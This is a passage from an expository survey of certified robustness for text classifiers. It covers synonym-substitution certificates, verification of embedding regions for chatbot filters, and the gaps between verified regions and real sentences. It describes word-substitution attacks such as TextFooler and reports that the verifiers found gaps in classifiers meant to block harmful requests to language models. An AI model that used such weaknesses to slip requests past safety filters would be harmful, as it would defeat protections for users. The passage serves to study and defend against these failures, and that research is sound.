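| Huang and colleagues | Synonyms from a paraphrase database, same part of speech | 3 | 76.5%, one-sentence reviews, by checking every text |
| Ye and colleagues | Counter-fitted cosine of at least 0.8 | All | 87.35%, full-length reviews, with BERT |

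The percentages can't be ranked against each other because each refers to a different set of allowed substitutions. When Ye and colleagues ran Jia's method with their own synonym lists, its certified accuracy was 79.74% instead of 74.2%. They also write that their classifier's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%, which follows only if TextFooler is restricted to their lists. TextFooler's released code accepts words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, including many that the certificate doesn't cover.

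In its 2022 paper, the causal-intervention method had the highest certified accuracy of the methods compared, at 76.45% on full-length film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews. Ye and colleagues had reported a higher figure for film reviews two years earlier, which is another reason not to compare certified accuracies across papers.

Later work has developed new proofs but kept similar synonym sets. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both define a word's synonyms as its k nearest neighbours within a maximum Euclidean distance. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models and chooses synonyms using WordNet and vector similarity. It removes less informative words before computing the certificate, so the result also depends on whether those words mattered.

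### Certifying a region of vectors

A sentence encoder can also serve as the first stage of the classifier being certified. The encoder turns each text into a vector, and a small network assigns a label to the vector. A verifier then proves that the small network gives the same label to every vector in some region, without analysing the encoder.

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) did this for two filters that a chatbot might need: one that recognises when a user is asking whether the chatbot is a robot, and one that recognises medical questions. The difficulty is that most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, whereas any grid of pixel values is an image. Nor can anyone run the encoder backwards to list the sentences that fall in a region. The researchers call this mismatch between regions of vectors and sets of sentences the "embedding gap".

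They compared two kinds of region. One is a small cube around each sentence's vector, in which no coordinate differs from the sentence's own by more than ε. The other is a box around the vectors of a sentence and several altered versions of it, such as versions with words changed or rewrites by a language model. To see how many real sentences each kind of region covers, they generated thousands of new variants and counted how many fell inside.

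| Questions | Region | Regions verified | New variants inside a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| About robots | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| About robots | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% |
| About robots | Boxes around word changes | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical | Boxes around rewrites | 50.09% | 28.74% |

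The smallest cubes are easy to verify because they are nearly empty. For medical questions, they contained 10 of the 11,209 new variants. The boxes do better than cubes of similar or smaller volume. With a more precise verifier and special training, the share verified rose to 45.12% for robot questions and 82.24% for medical ones. But the last column seems to count all the regions, including those that failed verification. The new variants were also made with much the same kinds of alteration as the boxes, so questions from real users may fall outside the boxes more often.

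*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) repeats the warning that the region around one sentence's vector may contain no other valid sentence. This also makes failed proofs hard to interpret. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies the method to classifiers that block harmful requests to language models. For all three types of classifier, the verifier found vectors in the "harmful" regions that the classifier labels harmless. The researchers can't say which requests would produce those vectors, and possibly none would. The result rules out a guarantee for the whole region, but it doesn't show that anyone could get a harmful request past the classifier.

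### Whether the sentences keep their meaning

A box around altered sentences makes sense only if those sentences keep the original's correct label. For Casadio and colleagues, two people rated 290 pairs of original and altered sentences from 1 ("completely different") to 4 ("exactly the same meaning"). One gave a 3 or 4 to about 85% of the pairs and the other to about 78%.

They were less sure about the rewrites by Vicuna, an open language model. For robot questions, they thought 78% and 70% of the rewrites kept the label, and they often disagreed about which ones did. Their agreement on labels across all the pairs was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. They did agree, though, that one rewrite was close in meaning but lost its label. The original mentioned having emotions and asked, "does that make you a computer or an actual human". The rewrite changed "you" to "it", so the question was no longer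 about the chatbot.

Casadio and colleagues also tried keeping only alterations whose cosine similarity to the original was above 0.6. Depending on the encoder, between 91% and 93% of Vicuna's rewrites of medical questions passed, whereas the two human raters had given a 3 or 4 to only 74% and 70% of the medical rewrites they rated. For robot questions, the share that passed ranged from 67% to 82%, so the choice of encoder also affected which sentences defined the boxes. The researchers still recommend the filter as a first step, but warn that it doesn't measure meaning directly.

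A verified region can contain sentences that belong to another class. Vicuna rewrote "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If the rewrite's vector lies in a verified region for robot questions, the proof guarantees that the filter will label it incorrectly. Casadio and colleagues propose reporting the share of regions that contain at least one sentence known to be from the wrong class. If a filter blocks medical questions, such a mistake makes it refuse a question unnecessarily. If the region was meant to contain only safe questions, it could include a dangerous one that the filter is proven to let through.

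### A wrong synonym inside the set and a paraphrase outside it

Jia and colleagues print sample attacks that draw on their lists of permitted words, and in three reviews "toughest" replaces "worst." For the negative review "It was the worst film of the festival," S(x) contains "It was the toughest film of the festival" if the replacement also passes the language-model filter.

"Worst" and "toughest" can be synonyms, since the worst part of a job is often the toughest. But a critic who calls a war film the toughest of the festival may well be recommending it. A certificate for the original review guarantees that the classifier labels both versions negative. A classifier that gave them different labels could not get the certificate, and training with interval bounds would train it to ignore the difference. In other samples, "You have to see this movie" became "You have to admire this movie",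 and "shot on a small budget" became "murdered on a tiny budget".

Combining the lists makes such texts more common. If half of the 8 candidates for each word are good, then 5¹⁰ of the 9¹⁰ versions of a 10-word text, or 0.3%, contain only good swaps or unchanged words. The other 99.7% contain at least one bad swap, though many of those won't change the correct label.

Jia and colleagues call robustness to a known set of changes necessary, but not sufficient, for truly understanding language. It isn't strictly necessary if the set contains reviews like the one with "toughest", because a model that understood the review might have to change its answer.

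The paraphrase "No film at the festival was worse" means the same as the original, but it isn't in S(x), which contains only texts that replace words one for one and keep their order. The classifier could label it positive without violating the certificate. The same is true of "Honestly, it was the worst film of the festival", which adds a word instead of replacing one.

The set also excludes many single-word changes. Of the 50,000 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, 24,389 have no permitted neighbours. If a review contains only such words, S(x) contains only the review itself, and any classifier that labels it correctly is robust by definition.

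This rewards a classifier for relying on words that can't change. Jia and colleagues saw this problem with out-of-vocabulary words and deleted them from the reviews, noting that relying on them would raise certified accuracy but wouldn't be a valid strategy for robustness. But they kept the 24,389 words without neighbours, so a classifier can still raise its certified accuracy by relying more on those.
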